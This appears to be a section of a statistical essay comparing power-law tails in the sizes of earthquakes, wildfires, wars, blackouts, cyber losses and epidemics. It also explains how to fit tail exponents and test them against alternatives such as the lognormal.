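Too few large epidemics have occurred to settle which mechanism, if any, shapes their sizes. Researchers have also claimed power-law tails for earthquakes, fires, wars, blackouts and cyber attacks, and some of these hazards have much better records or mechanisms that are easier to check. Below, size means seismic moment for earthquakes, area burned for fires, battle deaths for wars, customers without power for blackouts, and the number of organisations hit for cyber attacks.

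### Earthquakes

In 1944 the seismologists Beno Gutenberg and Charles Richter published the law now named after them, that the number of earthquakes in a region falls about tenfold with each unit of magnitude. Magnitude is a logarithmic measure of the seismic moment, which is the stiffness of the rock times the area of fault that slips times the average distance it slips. One unit of magnitude multiplies the moment by 10^1.5, or about 32. A tenfold fall in numbers for every 32-fold rise in moment is a power law with α = 1/1.5, or about 0.67.

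No other disaster has a better-documented power law than earthquakes. Corral and González (2018), in *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited*, found α = 0.655 for 2,883 earthquakes above magnitude 3.4 in Southern California, over almost six orders of magnitude. A lognormal fitted no better. Worldwide, 22,061 earthquakes between magnitudes 5.3 and 7.5 gave the same exponent. Among the 97 largest, from about magnitude 7.6 upwards, frequency fell faster with size, with α ≈ 1.1. The usual explanation is that a rupture of that size already extends through the full depth of the brittle crust, so it can grow only in length.

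The proposed mechanism for earthquakes is self-organised criticality, and faults have the features it requires. Plate movements load a fault over decades or centuries, each patch holds until the stress on it passes a threshold, and slip then spreads in seconds or minutes. Seismologists know this independently of the distribution of earthquake sizes. The exponent is harder to explain, because the simplest critical branching process gives 0.5 and the global estimate is 0.685, with a standard error of 0.009. The comparison also depends on whether a model's "size" represents seismic moment or rupture area. If slip grows in proportion to rupture length, moment is proportional to area^1.5, and an α of 0.67 for moment becomes 1 for area. Corral and González consider the mechanism plausible but extraordinarily difficult to establish, because the models are much simpler than real faults.

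The Gutenberg–Richter law cannot hold for arbitrarily large earthquakes, because with α below 1 the average moment would be infinite, and so would the energy that earthquakes release in the long run. Serra and Corral (2015), in *Deviation from power law of the global seismic moment distribution*, looked for a departure from the law in 6,150 shallow earthquakes above magnitude 5.75 between 1977 and 2013. They compared a pure power law with two alternatives in which an exponential factor steepens the fall around a "corner" magnitude but still allows larger earthquakes. With the better alternative, a truncated gamma distribution, they estimated the corner at 9.15 ± 0.27.

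The test result changed with almost every giant earthquake. On the data up to 2004, both alternatives fit clearly better than the power law. After the Sumatra earthquake of December 2004 only the truncated gamma did, and after the Tohoku earthquake of 2011 it too narrowly missed significance, with a test statistic of 3.5 against a critical value of about 3.8. That last result is weak evidence for a pure power law, because when Serra and Corral simulated catalogues of the same length from the truncated gamma, the test failed to detect the corner in about half of them.

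The choice matters a great deal for planning. Their fits imply the following rates for earthquakes of at least magnitude 9.5, the size of the largest on record, which struck Chile in 1960:

| Model | Average interval between earthquakes of magnitude 9.5 or more |
|---|---|
| Pure power law | about 40 years |
| Truncated gamma, corner one standard error higher (9.42) | about 600 years |
| Truncated gamma, best-fitting corner (9.15) | about 8,000 years |

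The Chilean earthquake, which predates the catalogue, makes the last row look too optimistic. For the other alternative, the tapered Gutenberg–Richter law, Corral and Serra (2019) found in *Time window to constrain the corner value of the global seismic-moment distribution* that the data allow any corner magnitude from 8.6 to 10.2, a 250-fold range in moment. Regional estimates can be lower. *Deviations of the distributions of seismic energies from the Gutenberg-Richter law* reports one of 8.1 ± 0.3 for the subduction zones around the Pacific.

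Zöller had earlier concluded that a reliable estimate might take 200,000 years of data. Corral and Serra show that this figure is mistaken because the calculation holds the largest observed earthquake fixed while the catalogue grows. They expect the range to narrow substantially by the end of this century. For example, if the distribution stopped abruptly at magnitude 9.5, data on about 14,000 earthquakes above magnitude 5.75 would probably narrow the limit to between 9.1 and 9.5, and the catalogue should reach that number around 2042.

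### Fires

The forest-fire model made wildfires a standard example of self-organised criticality. According to Corral and González, Malamud and colleagues were the first to compare the simulations with real fires, in 1998. Malamud's group reported power laws with α between 0.3 and 0.5 for burned areas in the United States and Australia. A later study of 18 ecological regions of the United States widened the range to between 0.3 and 0.75. If α is 0.3, a quarter of the fires that exceed a given size also exceed a hundred times that size. If α is 0.75, about 3% do.

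Better data have weakened the case for a power law in fire sizes. In 2016, Hantson and colleagues used satellite images to map burned areas in eight regions across the world. Fire sizes were compatible with a power law of limited range in two regions and followed a lognormal in four, and neither distribution fitted the other two. Corral and González reanalysed two of the regions. In Angola, a power law with α = 0.82 fits the 1,294 fires above 63 hectares, over 3.6 orders of magnitude, but a lognormal fits four times as many fires over a wider range. In Canada, only 13 of 408 fires lie in the pure power-law tail. A power law with an upper limit fits nearly all of the Canadian fires, but its α is only 0.15.

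Exponents that vary this much are a problem for any mechanism that predicts one value. Some researchers still find the forest-fire model useful. *The Random Domino Automaton on the Bethe Lattice and Power-Law Cluster-Size Distributions* credits it with reproducing some properties of real wildfires, though the model is obviously oversimplified.

Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, offered a rival explanation in which the power law comes from design, with no critical point involved. In their model, a forester who knows where sparks are likely plants trees on a grid and leaves gaps as firebreaks, aiming to keep as much timber as possible when a spark lands. The best layouts consist of compact patches, and the sizes of the patches that burn follow a power law over a range of tree densities.

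The power law follows from a short optimisation, which Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, worked out. Let p be the probability density of a spark at some place and s the area of the patch around it. A spark burns its whole patch, so each unit of area contributes p·s to the expected loss. A patch of area s needs a firebreak with a length proportional to √s, which costs c/√s per unit of area for some constant c. The forester therefore chooses s at each place to minimise

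p·s + c·s^(−1/2)

Setting the derivative to zero gives p = (c/2)·s^(−3/2). Patches are small where sparks are common and large where they are rare.

Now suppose that sparks cluster around one point with a normal distribution, so that p = p₀·e^(−r²/2σ²) at distance r. In two dimensions, the chance that a spark lands farther out than r is e^(−r²/2σ²), which is just p/p₀. A fire exceeds size s if its spark lands where p is below (c/2)·s^(−3/2). Therefore

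S(s) ∝ s^(−3/2)

and α = 3/2. Spark locations with a thin-tailed distribution have produced fires with a fat-tailed one, because the forester spends little on protecting places where sparks are rare. In d dimensions the same argument gives α = 1 + 1/d, and simulations in one and two dimensions agreed with it.

Real fires have an α of about 1/2, as Newman and colleagues acknowledge, so very large ones are far more common than the model implies. The model can match this value with a different pattern of sparks. If p falls as r^(−3), the chance of a spark beyond r falls as 1/r, which is proportional to p^(1/3), and α becomes 1/2. But then the power law in fire sizes comes from a power law in spark locations, and matching one exponent is weak evidence for a mechanism that can produce many.

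The mechanism also depends on the forester caring only about the average yield. When Newman and colleagues gave the forester an aversion to large losses, the power law no longer extended to the largest sizes. On a grid of 128 by 128 sites, the average yield fell only from 90.4% to 88.8% of the forest under the strongest aversion for which they report a yield. People who design a system and fear ruin therefore have reason to remove the tail, so a fat tail in a designed system suggests that nobody was optimising against disaster.

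Carlson and Doyle state that their model does not represent any specific system and is at best remotely connected with forest management. They suggest disturbing a system to tell whether its power law comes from design or criticality. In an optimised forest, a single gap in a firebreak lets a fire into the next patch, and a change in where sparks land can make large fires more common than small ones. A random forest at its critical point barely reacts to either change. The idea of optimisation can also extend to unmanaged land. *Dynamic Resource Allocation in Disaster Response* explains that plants adapted to a fire regime trade growth against resilience.

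The most direct test is of halted growth, not of either theory. In the North American fire records described earlier, the ratio of stopping rate to growth rate did not appear constant, which counts against halted growth as the source of a power law. An insurer or a fire service would do better to start with a lognormal or a power law with an upper limit.

### Wars

Lewis Fry Richardson, a meteorologist, collected deadly quarrels, from murders to world wars, and sorted them by the logarithm of the number of deaths. In 1948 he reported that frequency fell steadily with size. Wars became somewhat less than three times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths, which implies an α a little below 0.5.

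Aaron Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, tested this on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The tail contains the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths and extends over more than three orders of magnitude to World War II, with 16.6 million. Clauset estimated α at 0.53 (standard error 0.07), and a power law passed the goodness-of-fit test. With this exponent, 1.6% of the wars in the tail, or about 0.8 of the 51, should be at least as deadly as World War II, so World War II is not an outlier. The 1.6% is uncertain, however, because raising or lowering α by two standard errors changes it to about 0.5% or 5%.

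The best-known mechanism for war sizes comes from Lars-Erik Cederman's *Modeling the Size of Wars* (2003), which simulates states that grow by conquest on a grid. States decide whether to attack partly by looking at their neighbourhood, so one war makes others nearby more likely. Improving technology lets them project power over longer distances. The simulated wars had a power-law distribution of sizes, which Cederman attributed to the combination of technological change and these context-dependent decisions. He linked the result to self-organised criticality.

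In Cederman's model, spreading conflict can produce a power law in war sizes, but Cederman built it to explain a power law that was already known, so the match is not an independent test. Spread between states also cannot explain the full range of war deaths. Deaths vary more than a thousandfold, while the number of states fighting varies only from two in the smallest wars to a few dozen in the world wars. Most of the variation in deaths must come from how long wars last, how intensely states fight them and how large their populations are.

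Differences in population may explain part of the tail in war deaths. Newman's α of 0.8 for wars, based on deaths relative to population, implies a thinner tail than Clauset's, as expected if large countries have deadlier wars simply because they are large. The two estimates use different lists of wars, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The data also leave room for doubt. Lists of interstate wars omit civil wars such as the Taiping Rebellion, which killed many millions, and battle deaths omit most civilians. World War II can count as one war or several, since large-scale fighting between Japan and China began in 1937. With only 51 events, merging or splitting the largest ones noticeably changes the end of the tail. When Clauset, Shalizi and Newman applied their widely used tests to war intensity, they could not distinguish a power law from alternatives such as the lognormal.

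It is also unclear whether the process that produces wars has stayed the same, since no war between states since 1945 has approached the size of the world wars. Clauset found that a gap this long is not unusual if the process has not changed, and that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend. The risk may still have changed, but the record is too short to detect it.

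### Blackouts

Cascading failure in a power grid looks like a natural candidate for a critical process, because a failed line shifts its load onto others. Some models treat the cascade as a critical branching process, which gives α = 1/2. Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020), in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, argue that the power law comes instead from the sizes of the cities that lose power.

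Of the 1,341 blackouts in US government reports from 2002 to 2018, the 448 that affected more than about 140,000 customers gave α = 1.31, with a standard error of 0.08. A tail with this many events and this slope typically spans about two orders of magnitude. The 580 US cities with more than about 52,500 people gave α = 1.37, with the same standard error. The blackout estimate rules out the simplest form of critical branching, which predicts α = 1/2. With that exponent, 10% of the blackouts above the threshold would exceed it a hundredfold, compared with only 0.24% under α = 1.31.

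Their model starts with n cities and the lines between them. Because generating costs rise with output, the cheapest plan spreads generation as evenly as the lines allow. Suppose one city is so large that the demand of all the others is negligible, and call its demand y. Each of the other cities then generates λy/n for it, where λ, between 0 and 1, measures how heavily the operators load the lines. A line fails, the flow moves to other lines, and some of those overload and fail too. If the cascade cuts off k cities from the large one, the shortage is

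(k/n)·λ·y

The cascade runs the same way whatever the value of y, because the line limits grow with the flows. A city twice as large therefore suffers a shortage twice as large, and blackout sizes have the same α as city sizes. Nesti and colleagues prove that the largest blackouts in their model nearly always arise from one very large city and a few disconnections, not from an accumulation of many small failures.

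They checked the argument in simulations. When city sizes had a thin-tailed distribution, blackout sizes had no fat tail either. They found no power law on a model of the German grid, and they attribute this to too few different cities, since the grid has fewer than 600 nodes and its cities do not change size between simulations. About 10,000 nodes would be needed. But at a moderate load, nearly 98% of the simulated German blackouts involved a single disconnection, as the theory predicts, whereas critical branching would involve many small steps.

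This is better evidence than a straight line on a log-log plot, because the exponent of the cause comes from separate data, but it is not confirmation. The two exponents are uncertain enough that a true difference of 0.2 would be hard to notice, and the German cascades are simulated. The US reports include storms that break local lines without any cascade. One giant city also cannot fully explain the largest blackout of the period, in August 2003, which cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, only about 8 million of them in New York City.

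If Nesti and colleagues are right, strengthening the grid reduces the number of large blackouts without changing how slowly their frequency falls with size. In their formula, lowering λ from 0.9 to 0.7 cuts the chance of a large blackout by about 29%, not counting any effect on how cascades unfold. They suggest spending on local generation and storage instead, because the durations of blackouts have a much thinner tail than their sizes, and a city can prepare for an outage of a given length.

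### Tails inherited from what a disaster strikes

The blackout argument is an instance of the rule, met earlier with epidemic deaths, that one fat-tailed factor can give a whole product its exponent. If X, the number of people or the amount of property in a disaster's path, has S(x) ≈ K·x^(−α), and the disaster destroys an independent share f of it, then

P(f·X > x) ≈ E[f^α]·K·x^(−α)

The share affects only the constant. The disaster itself need not be critical, compound or spread in any particular way.

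Janicka, Sloothaak and colleagues (2026), in *Heavy Tails in Dynamic Flow Networks*, extend the result from power grids to other networks in which overloads spread, such as roads and processing systems. They prove that under fairly mild conditions a fat-tailed input gives a fat-tailed disruption, and that the largest disruptions typically occur when one node is far larger than the rest. This supports the blackout explanation by showing that it does not depend on the details of one power-flow model. The predicted exponent also changes from α to α/δ if doubling all inputs multiplies the cost of a disruption by 2^δ.

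When blackout size is measured in customers without power, δ = 1, so blackouts have the same α as city sizes. If damage instead rose with the square of the inputs (δ = 2), an α of 1.37 would become 0.69, and the average damage would be infinite. An analyst who uses the exponent for customers to estimate the one for dollars therefore needs to know δ. The theorem covers failures caused by overload, which can spread between distant parts of a network. Janicka and colleagues put epidemics and wildfires in a separate class because these spread locally.

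Corral and González call a related class of explanations "power-law-in, power-law-out" and do not accept it as a genuine mechanism, because the input remains unexplained. The objection is fair if the aim is to explain where power laws come from, but it matters less to a planner, who can measure the input. Census data show how city sizes are distributed and, more usefully, the population of the largest city, which limits how many people a disaster that strikes one city can affect.

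Local epidemics fit this pattern, but pandemics do not, because they reach nearly every city and so expose almost the same total population each time. Differences between pandemics must therefore come from the share f, which cannot have a power-law tail because it never exceeds 1.

Inheritance also means that people help determine the tail of the distribution of disaster sizes when they decide what stands in a disaster's path. Carlson and Doyle cite a report that attributed rising losses from natural disasters to the concentration of people and infrastructure in high-risk areas.

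### Cyber losses

Cyber insurers worry most about single events that hit thousands of companies at once, and only a few have occurred. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, tried to learn about such events from small ones. They had a language model sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 into isolated losses and losses that shared a cause. This produced more than 150 events with at least two victims each, covering over 5,000 claims. Four of the events were catastrophes with estimated losses of $1 billion or more: MOVEit, Change Healthcare, CDK Global and CrowdStrike. The researchers checked 600 claims by hand and found four errors.

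Insurance payouts are a poor measure of economic loss because policies have deductibles and limits. Henderson and colleagues therefore ranked events by the number of victims, giving more weight to years with fewer claims. They report a density exponent of 1.74, so α = 0.74, and an event ten times larger is 5.5 times rarer. The power law passed the usual goodness-of-fit test (p = 0.52). A lognormal and a power law with an exponential cutoff both fitted slightly better, though not significantly. Henderson and colleagues kept the pure power law because they wanted a worst case.

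The test is weak. The paper does not state how many events lie above the fitted threshold, and a small tail would pass almost any test. The smallest events have two victims and all events together have little more than 5,000 claims, so the data cover about three orders of magnitude at most.

Extending the fitted line past MOVEit, the event with the most victims, gives an event 100 times larger about once in 206 years on average. Henderson and colleagues put MOVEit's loss at $2 billion, so they estimate that the larger event would cost $200 billion. This estimate assumes that small and very large events come from the same distribution and that losses rise in proportion to victims, and the fit cannot test either assumption. CDK Global had the seventh-highest number of victims but cost over $1 billion. If losses rose as the 0.8 power of the number of victims, the larger event would cost about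 $80 billion, and with a power of 1.2 about $500 billion.

The historical evidence for the fit is mixed. The fit implies one event ten times the size of MOVEit in 28 years, but if MOVEit is valued at $1 billion, nine such events have occurred since 1998. Henderson and colleagues reply that 82% of the losses in the historical list fell between 1998 and 2004, and that a slightly higher benchmark leaves only one event since 2005. But if the risk changed that much after 2004, it can change again, and estimating a 206-year interval from five years of claims assumes that it will not.

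The 206 years is also an average over 10,000 resampled data sets, with a standard deviation of 621 years. A few very long intervals pull the average up, and if the intervals are roughly lognormal, the median is about 65 years. An insurer needs the average yearly chance, which is always higher than one divided by the average interval, so the 206 years is not the worst case that Henderson and colleagues intended. Their figure of 906 years for an event 1,000 times the size of MOVEit is inconsistent with their other figures. Under pure power laws, the average interval must grow by at least as large a factor from 100 to 1,000 times as it does from 10 to 100 times, so the figure should be above 1,500 years.

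Henderson and colleagues suggest that the mechanism is the network of companies that share technology, and they associate power laws with self-organising critical systems, but they test neither idea. It seems at least as likely that the tail is inherited from the number of customers each supplier has. Each of the four catastrophes began at a single widely used supplier: a file-transfer program, a processor of medical payments, a software provider for car dealers and a security company. If suppliers' customer numbers have a fat tail, the events will have one too. Insurers could test this by comparing the exponent for victims with the exponent for customers, as Nesti and colleagues did for blackouts and cities. Customer numbers would also give insurers an upper limit on direct victims, since a failure at one supplier directly affects only that supplier's customers.

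### The hazards compared

The catastrophes with the best records do not always have the best-supported mechanisms. Earthquakes have by far the best record, but no theory has yet predicted their exponent convincingly. The exponent for blackouts is the only one in the table that someone could have estimated in advance from separate data.

| Hazard | α | Events in the tail and range | Quality of mechanism | Quality of record |
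|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes | 0.65–0.69; about 1.1 above magnitude 7.6 | 2,883 over almost six orders (California); 22,061 over three (world) | Good: slow loading and sudden slip are known from direct observation, but the exponent is unexplained | Excellent up to magnitude 7.6, poor above 9 |
| Fires | 0.15–0.82, depending on region | 1,294 over 3.6 orders (Angola) | Mixed: two rival theories, and growth and stopping rates do not fit a simple power law | Good, and often favours a lognormal |
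| Blackouts | 1.31 | 448 over about two orders | Fairly good: city sizes give a similar exponent, but the cascades are simulated | Fairly good, but mixes cascades with storm damage |
| Wars | about 0.5; 0.8 relative to population | 51 over 3.4 orders | Weak: a simulation built to reproduce the power law | Fair: few events and disputed definitions |
| Cyber events | 0.74 | Number unstated, from about 150 events; at most about three orders | Weak: suggested but untested | Poor: five years of insurance claims |
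| Epidemics | 0.62 | 25 over just under three orders | Mixed: compounding is well established, but a constant stopping rate is not | Poor: rough estimates over 2,500 years |

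## Fitting a tail and testing it against alternatives

The exponents compared so far came from different fitting methods, and that choice can affect an exponent as much as the data do. In a sound procedure, the analyst chooses a threshold u, estimates α from the events above it, checks by simulation whether a power law could plausibly have produced those events, and compares the power law with alternatives such as the lognormal. Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman combined these steps into a widely used method in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*. Below, size means total deaths for epidemics and distance travelled for human mobility.

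### Estimating α above a given threshold

Choosing a threshold means estimating α at many candidate thresholds, so it helps to start with the estimate. Above u, a power law has the density (α/u)·(u/x)^(1+α). The likelihood of n observed events is the product of their densities. Leaving out terms that do not contain α, its logarithm is

n·ln α − α·Σ ln(x/u)

where the sum runs over the n events. Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives the value that makes the observed events most likely:

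α = n / Σ ln(x/u)

If x follows a power law above a threshold u, ln(x/u) has an exponential distribution with mean 1/α, so the estimate of α is one divided by the average of ln(x/u). Statisticians call this the Hill estimator, and its standard error is about α/√n, where n is the number of observations above u.

Five epidemics on Cirillo and Taleb's list killed more than 10 million people, and three of them killed more than 50 million.

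| Epidemic | Deaths (millions) | ln(x/u), u = 10 million | ln(x/u), u = 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death | 137.5 | 2.62 | 1.01 |
| Plague of Justinian | 62.5 | 1.83 | 0.22 |
| 1918 influenza | 58.5 | 1.77 | 0.16 |
| HIV/AIDS | 30 | 1.10 | |
| Third plague pandemic | 18.5 | 0.62 | |
| Sum | | 7.93 | 1.39 |
| α | | 5/7.93 = 0.63 | 3/1.39 = 2.2 |
| Standard error | | 0.28 | 1.2 |

Two estimates of α, 0.63 and 2.2, differ only in the threshold used for the fit. An epidemic that has killed 50 million people has a 23% chance of killing 500 million if α = 0.63, and about a 0.7% chance if α = 2.2.

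The standard errors understate how unreliable these estimates are. The Hill estimator has a skewed distribution, and its average is n/(n − 1) times the true value, which is 25% too high for five events and 50% too high for three. Exact 95% confidence intervals are 0.2 to 1.3 for the five epidemics and 0.4 to 5.2 for the three. The first interval includes 1, so we can't tell from these five epidemics whether the mean is infinite. Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50 events in the tail for a reliable estimate.

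Another problem is that historical death tolls are mostly round numbers and people like to choose round thresholds, so a toll can equal the threshold exactly and not count as above it. The Cocoliztli epidemic of 1545–48 in Mexico has an estimated toll of exactly 10 million, so a threshold of u = 10 million excludes it. Lowering u to 9.9 million includes it and raises α from 0.63 to 0.75.

The formula for continuous data can be inaccurate for small whole numbers, such as the number of companies hit by a cyber attack. When Clauset and colleagues applied it to simulated whole-number data that started at 1 and had a true α of 1.5, it gave 3.5. Replacing u with u − ½ in the formula makes the estimate accurate to about 1% when u is at least 6. For smaller u, the analyst needs the exact formula for whole numbers.

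### Choosing the threshold

A threshold that is too low includes events that do not follow the power law, and one that is too high discards events that do. Clauset and colleagues tested both mistakes on 5,000 simulated data sets in which the power law began at 100. The average estimate of α became inaccurate quickly as the assumed threshold fell below 100 but only slowly as it rose above, so it is safer to err on the high side.

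Their rule is to fit α at every candidate threshold u and keep the threshold with the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the fitted curve and the data. This distance is the largest gap, at any size, between the observed share of events above that size and the share that the fitted power law gives. It grows if u is too low, because the power law has the wrong shape, and if u is too high, because few events remain and random scatter increases. In their simulations the rule worked well with about 1,000 or more events above the threshold, which is far more than any list of historical epidemics contains.

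Corral and Deluca (2012), in *Fitting and goodness-of-fit test of non-truncated and truncated power-law distributions*, object that the method sometimes rejects simulated data whose tail is a power law, and that it works badly when the power law has an upper limit. They instead test the goodness of fit at many thresholds and choose among those that pass. In the version Corral applied to epidemics, the analyst tries 50 thresholds for every tenfold range of sizes and takes the lowest one with a p-value above 0.20.

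This rule finds the longest tail for which the test does not reject a power law. If the data bend gradually away from a power law, the p-value at the chosen threshold will be only just above 0.20, because the test rejects the power law at slightly lower thresholds. Corral's fits to three versions of the epidemic list all have p-values between 0.20 and 0.22. Such a p-value is not evidence for a power law. If the tail steepens with size, as a lognormal's does, the rule also tends to give a lower α than a higher threshold would.

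Many analysts instead plot the estimate of α against the threshold (a Hill plot) and look for a range where the estimate stays level. This is more subjective than choosing a single threshold by a rule, but it shows how much the estimate depends on the threshold. Whatever the method, α is worth reporting for several thresholds. Clauset and colleagues also recommend resampling the events at random, with replacement, and choosing the threshold again each time, so that the spread of the results shows how uncertain the threshold is.

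### Testing the fit by simulation

An analyst can fit a power law to any list of positive numbers, so the fit needs a separate test. Clauset and colleagues test whether the data lie farther from the fitted curve than they would by chance if the power law were true.

The analyst generates thousands of artificial lists of the same length as the real one. Suppose 25 of 72 epidemics lie above the threshold. Each artificial epidemic has a 25/72 chance of getting a death toll from the fitted power law, and otherwise gets one of the 47 smaller real tolls at random. The analyst fits each artificial list with its own threshold and its own α, and measures its distance from the fitted curve. The p-value is the share of artificial lists that lie farther from their fitted curves than the real list does from its own. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less. About 2,500 artificial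 lists are enough to estimate p to within 0.01.

Refitting every list is essential because the standard tables for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test are valid only for a curve fixed in advance. Here the curve is fitted to the data, which makes the distance smaller, so a bad fit can pass if judged by those tables. *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* gives a corrected table for exponents estimated by maximum likelihood.

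In this test, unlike in most, a high p-value favors the proposed hypothesis, but it is weak evidence when there are few events. Clauset and colleagues drew samples from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution. With 100 events or fewer, the average p-value was above 0.1 for all three, so the test could not reject a power law even for the exponential data. It distinguished them only as the samples grew. Passing the test with 25 events is therefore almost no evidence about which distribution is correct.

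### Comparing the power law with a lognormal

The last step compares the power law directly with an alternative distribution. For each event above the threshold, the analyst calculates the log probability density under the best-fitting power law and subtracts the log density under the best-fitting alternative. The sum of these differences is the log-likelihood ratio. A positive sum favours the power law over the alternative.

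The sign of the sum is unreliable on its own, because a few events can change it. Quang Vuong's test estimates how much the sum would vary by chance. If the individual differences have a standard deviation of s, the sum of n of them has a standard deviation of about s·√n, and a sum much smaller than that does not show which model fits better. In simulations by Clauset and colleagues, classifying data as power-law or lognormal by the sign alone often gave the wrong answer with moderate samples. When they left inconclusive cases undecided, the error rate fell to a few in a thousand. In this test, a low p-value means that the sign is probably not due to chance.

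The comparison works differently when the alternative includes the power law as a special case, as a power law with an exponential cutoff does. The alternative then always fits at least as well, so the test is whether it fits better by more than chance would allow. Serra and Corral used such a test for giant earthquakes.

The power law is a limiting case of the lognormal. On a log-log plot, the lognormal density has a slope of −1 − (ln x − μ)/σ², where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of ln x. If σ² grows without limit while −μ/σ² stays equal to α, the slope approaches −(1 + α) at every x, which is the slope of a power law with tail exponent α. Above a fixed threshold, the best lognormal can therefore never fit worse than the best power law. If software reports a better fit for the power law, it has not searched close enough to this limit. The data can show that the lognormal's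 extra parameter is unnecessary, but they cannot rule out the lognormal in favor of the power law.

Corral uses this relationship for a test that needs no fitting. He divides the standard deviation of ln(x/u) by its mean, a ratio called the logarithmic coefficient of variation. For a power law, ln(x/u) is exponential and the ratio is 1. For a lognormal, ln(x/u) follows a normal distribution cut off at zero, and the ratio is below 1. The test rejects the power law in favour of the lognormal if the ratio is significantly below 1.

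For the five epidemics above 10 million deaths, the ratio is 0.48, which favors the lognormal. However, a true power law gives a ratio this low in about 7% of samples of five, so the test does not reject the power law at the usual 5% level. For the three epidemics above 50 million deaths, the ratio is 1.02, almost exactly what a power law predicts, but three events are too few for this to be useful evidence.

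The test has the same weakness as the others when the tail is short. Ferres and Gonçalves (2026), in *The power law in human mobility is a mixture artifact*, tried it on simulated lognormal data. The largest 100 values passed as a power law in 90% of their simulations, and the largest 500 passed in only half. Almost any lognormal has a top end that looks like a power law, so finding such a top end in real data doesn't rule out a lognormal.

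### Four common tools that mislead

Many studies estimate the exponent by drawing a histogram on logarithmic axes and fitting a line by least squares. Clauset and colleagues tried this on 10,000 simulated events with α = 1.5. A histogram with equal bins gave α = 0.39, with a reported standard error of 0.05. The fitted exponent implies that 17% of events exceed 100 times the threshold, when the true share is 0.1%. The estimate is too low partly because most bins far out in the tail are empty. Zero has no logarithm, so the analyst drops those bins and keeps only those that contain events, which makes the line too flat.

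Fitting a line to the survival function works better because it needs no bins. In the same experiment it gave 1.487, but the reported standard error was 0.0003, which put the estimate more than 40 standard errors from the true value. The reported error was too small because its formula assumes the points are independent. Each point on the curve counts all larger events, so neighbouring points are correlated.

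Fitting a line through the ranks of the five largest epidemics also understates the uncertainty. It gives α = 0.80 with a standard error of 0.13, less than half that of the Hill estimate. The line explains 93% of the variance, but this is no evidence for a power law because a lognormal can look almost as straight.

A mean-excess plot shows, for each threshold u, the average amount by which events larger than u exceed it. For a power law with α above 1, this average equals u/(α − 1), so the plot rises in a straight line. Cirillo and Taleb plotted the mean excess for epidemics and took its rise as a sign of a fat tail.

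Corral points out that when α is below 1, the mean excess is infinite, so the plot has nothing to estimate. The sample average is still finite, but it depends mainly on the largest event. The average excess over 10 million deaths is 51 million, or 32 million without the Black Death. Putting 51 million into the formula gives α = 1.2, twice the Hill estimate. Because the average of a finite list is always finite, the formula always gives α above 1 and cannot detect an infinite mean.

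The mean excess plot cannot identify a lognormal either, since the mean excess of a lognormal also rises with the threshold u. Corral could not tell plots of samples from his fitted lognormal apart from the plot of the real data. Averaging ln(x/u) avoids the problem of an infinite mean, because the logarithm of a power-law quantity has a finite mean. Plotting that average against u amounts to a Hill plot.

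The maximum-to-sum plot tracks the largest event so far as a share of the running total. If the mean is finite, the share tends to zero as the list grows. The Black Death made up 65% of all deaths on the list up to that point and still makes up 39%, and Cirillo and Taleb concluded that the mean is probably infinite.

The largest entry's share of the total can take a very long time to approach zero, even when the mean is finite. In the lognormal that Corral fitted, half of the mean comes from epidemics with more than 14 billion deaths, which occur about once in 5,000 epidemics. (The fitted curve isn't capped at the world's population.) A list would need many thousands of entries before its average stabilized and its largest entry became a small share of the total. A list of 72 entries is too short to distinguish a finite mean from an infinite one.

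Every event of size x above the threshold u has a positive ln(x/u), so the Hill estimator always gives a positive α, and therefore a positive tail index ξ, even for data without a heavy tail. If sizes had an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 million, the estimated α would be about 2.8 for events above 2 million and 5.9 for events above 5 million. Cirillo and Taleb present a Hill plot with ξ above 1 as further support for infinite moments. Corral replies that a positive ξ from this method cannot be evidence of a fat tail, because the method assumes one.

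A Hill plot is useful because it shows how the estimate of α changes as the threshold u increases. The estimate should level off under a power law and keep rising under a thinner tail. The Hill estimator assumes a power law, but the generalised Pareto distribution also allows thinner tails, because its ξ can be zero or negative. Cirillo and Taleb's estimate of ξ from that distribution, 1.62 with a standard error of 0.52, is therefore better evidence than their Hill plot. It still does not exclude a broad lognormal, which gives a positive ξ at any threshold low enough to leave sufficient events from a short list.

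### What strict tests found in other data

Clauset and colleagues applied the full recipe to 24 data sets that researchers had described as power laws. Seventeen passed the goodness-of-fit test and seven failed. Only one, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*, earned their top rating, which required an excellent fit and no plausible rival. For most of the others, the lognormal could not be excluded. Five of the data sets concern disasters:

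| Data set | α | Events in the tail | p-value of the fit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wars, 1816–1980 (deaths relative to population) | 0.7 ± 0.2 | 70 | 0.20 | Power law plausible, and so is a lognormal |
| Terrorist attacks, 1968–2006 (deaths) | 1.4 ± 0.2 | 547 | 0.68 | Power law plausible, and so is a lognormal |
| US blackouts, 1984–2002 (customers) | 1.3 ± 0.3 | 59 | 0.62 | Power law plausible, and so is a lognormal |
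| US wildfires, 1986–1996 (acres) | 1.2 ± 0.3 | 521 | 0.05 | Power law rejected; a cutoff fits better |
| California earthquakes, 1910–1992 (maximum amplitude) | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 11,697 | 0.00 | Power law rejected; a cutoff fits better |

The results for wars and blackouts are weak support, since almost any distribution passes the test with fewer than 100 events. The rejection for earthquakes is more surprising, because they have the best-documented power law of any disaster, and Corral and González found that a power law without an upper limit described a different Californian catalogue well. The threshold may explain the disagreement. When Clauset and colleagues resampled the earthquake data, the chosen threshold varied by about 100 times its own value, so the fit may have included small earthquakes that early instruments often missed. With nearly 12,000 events, even a slight departure from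 a power law is enough to fail the test. A rejection can mean that the law is wrong, that the threshold is wrong, or that the law is only a good approximation. To distinguish these, the analyst has to look at where the curve departs from the data.

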